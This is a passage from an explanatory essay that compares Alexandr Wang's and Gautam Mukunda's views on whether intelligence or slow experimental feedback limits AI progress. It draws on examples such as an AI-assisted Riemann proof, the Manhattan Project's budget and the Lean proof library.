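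Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks that intelligence is no longer the main obstacle. He says the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (Raj, *Superintelligence is arriving*, 2026). Plumbing means the connections between a model and the tools, data and people it works with. Wang points to December 2024, when o3 did extremely well on a difficult American school mathematics competition. Models were still poor at most jobs, but over the next two years they became much better at programming, cybersecurity and working as agents. He expects the Riemann proof to lead to wider gains in the same way. He also thinks models will be able to automate all AI research, because he considers it much less demanding than that proof.

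His ranking of tasks by how hard people find them is the weak point. A person who can prove a great theorem can usually learn to plan a wedding, but a machine may not be able to. Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that turned the solar system into computers to work on the Riemann hypothesis. The actual proof took six weeks and came from a system that still needed an expert to choose the approach. Some people had underestimated what AI could do, and others had assumed that doing it would require a more general system.

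Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, takes the opposing view in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times. He argues that AI has advanced most in mathematics, programming and weather forecasting because these fields have plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Curing cancer, by contrast, requires experiments on living things, which can take years to respond. He also expects the gains from intelligence to shrink over time, because people apply it first where it helps most.

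Mukunda's historical example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The laboratory at Los Alamos, full of brilliant physicists, accounted for only 4% of the cost, while 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. This shows that intelligence wasn't enough by itself. But budget shares don't measure importance, since the plants would have been useless without a bomb design.

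Wang's "experimentation" is largely what Mukunda calls slow feedback, so the two readings disagree mainly about how much it will hold AI back. The precedent of 2024 doesn't settle this, because programming and cybersecurity also give quick, clear results. The range of fields that give such results can grow. A century ago, nobody could check a proof automatically, and mathematics became better suited to AI partly because people spent years building Lean and its library. Similar tools might help in chemistry or engineering, where simulations are already useful, but researchers can't yet use a program to determine whether a new drug will work in patients. Genewein and colleagues mention groups of agents that propose existing drugs for new diseases. The agents can compare their proposals very quickly, but doctors still have to test the best ones on people.
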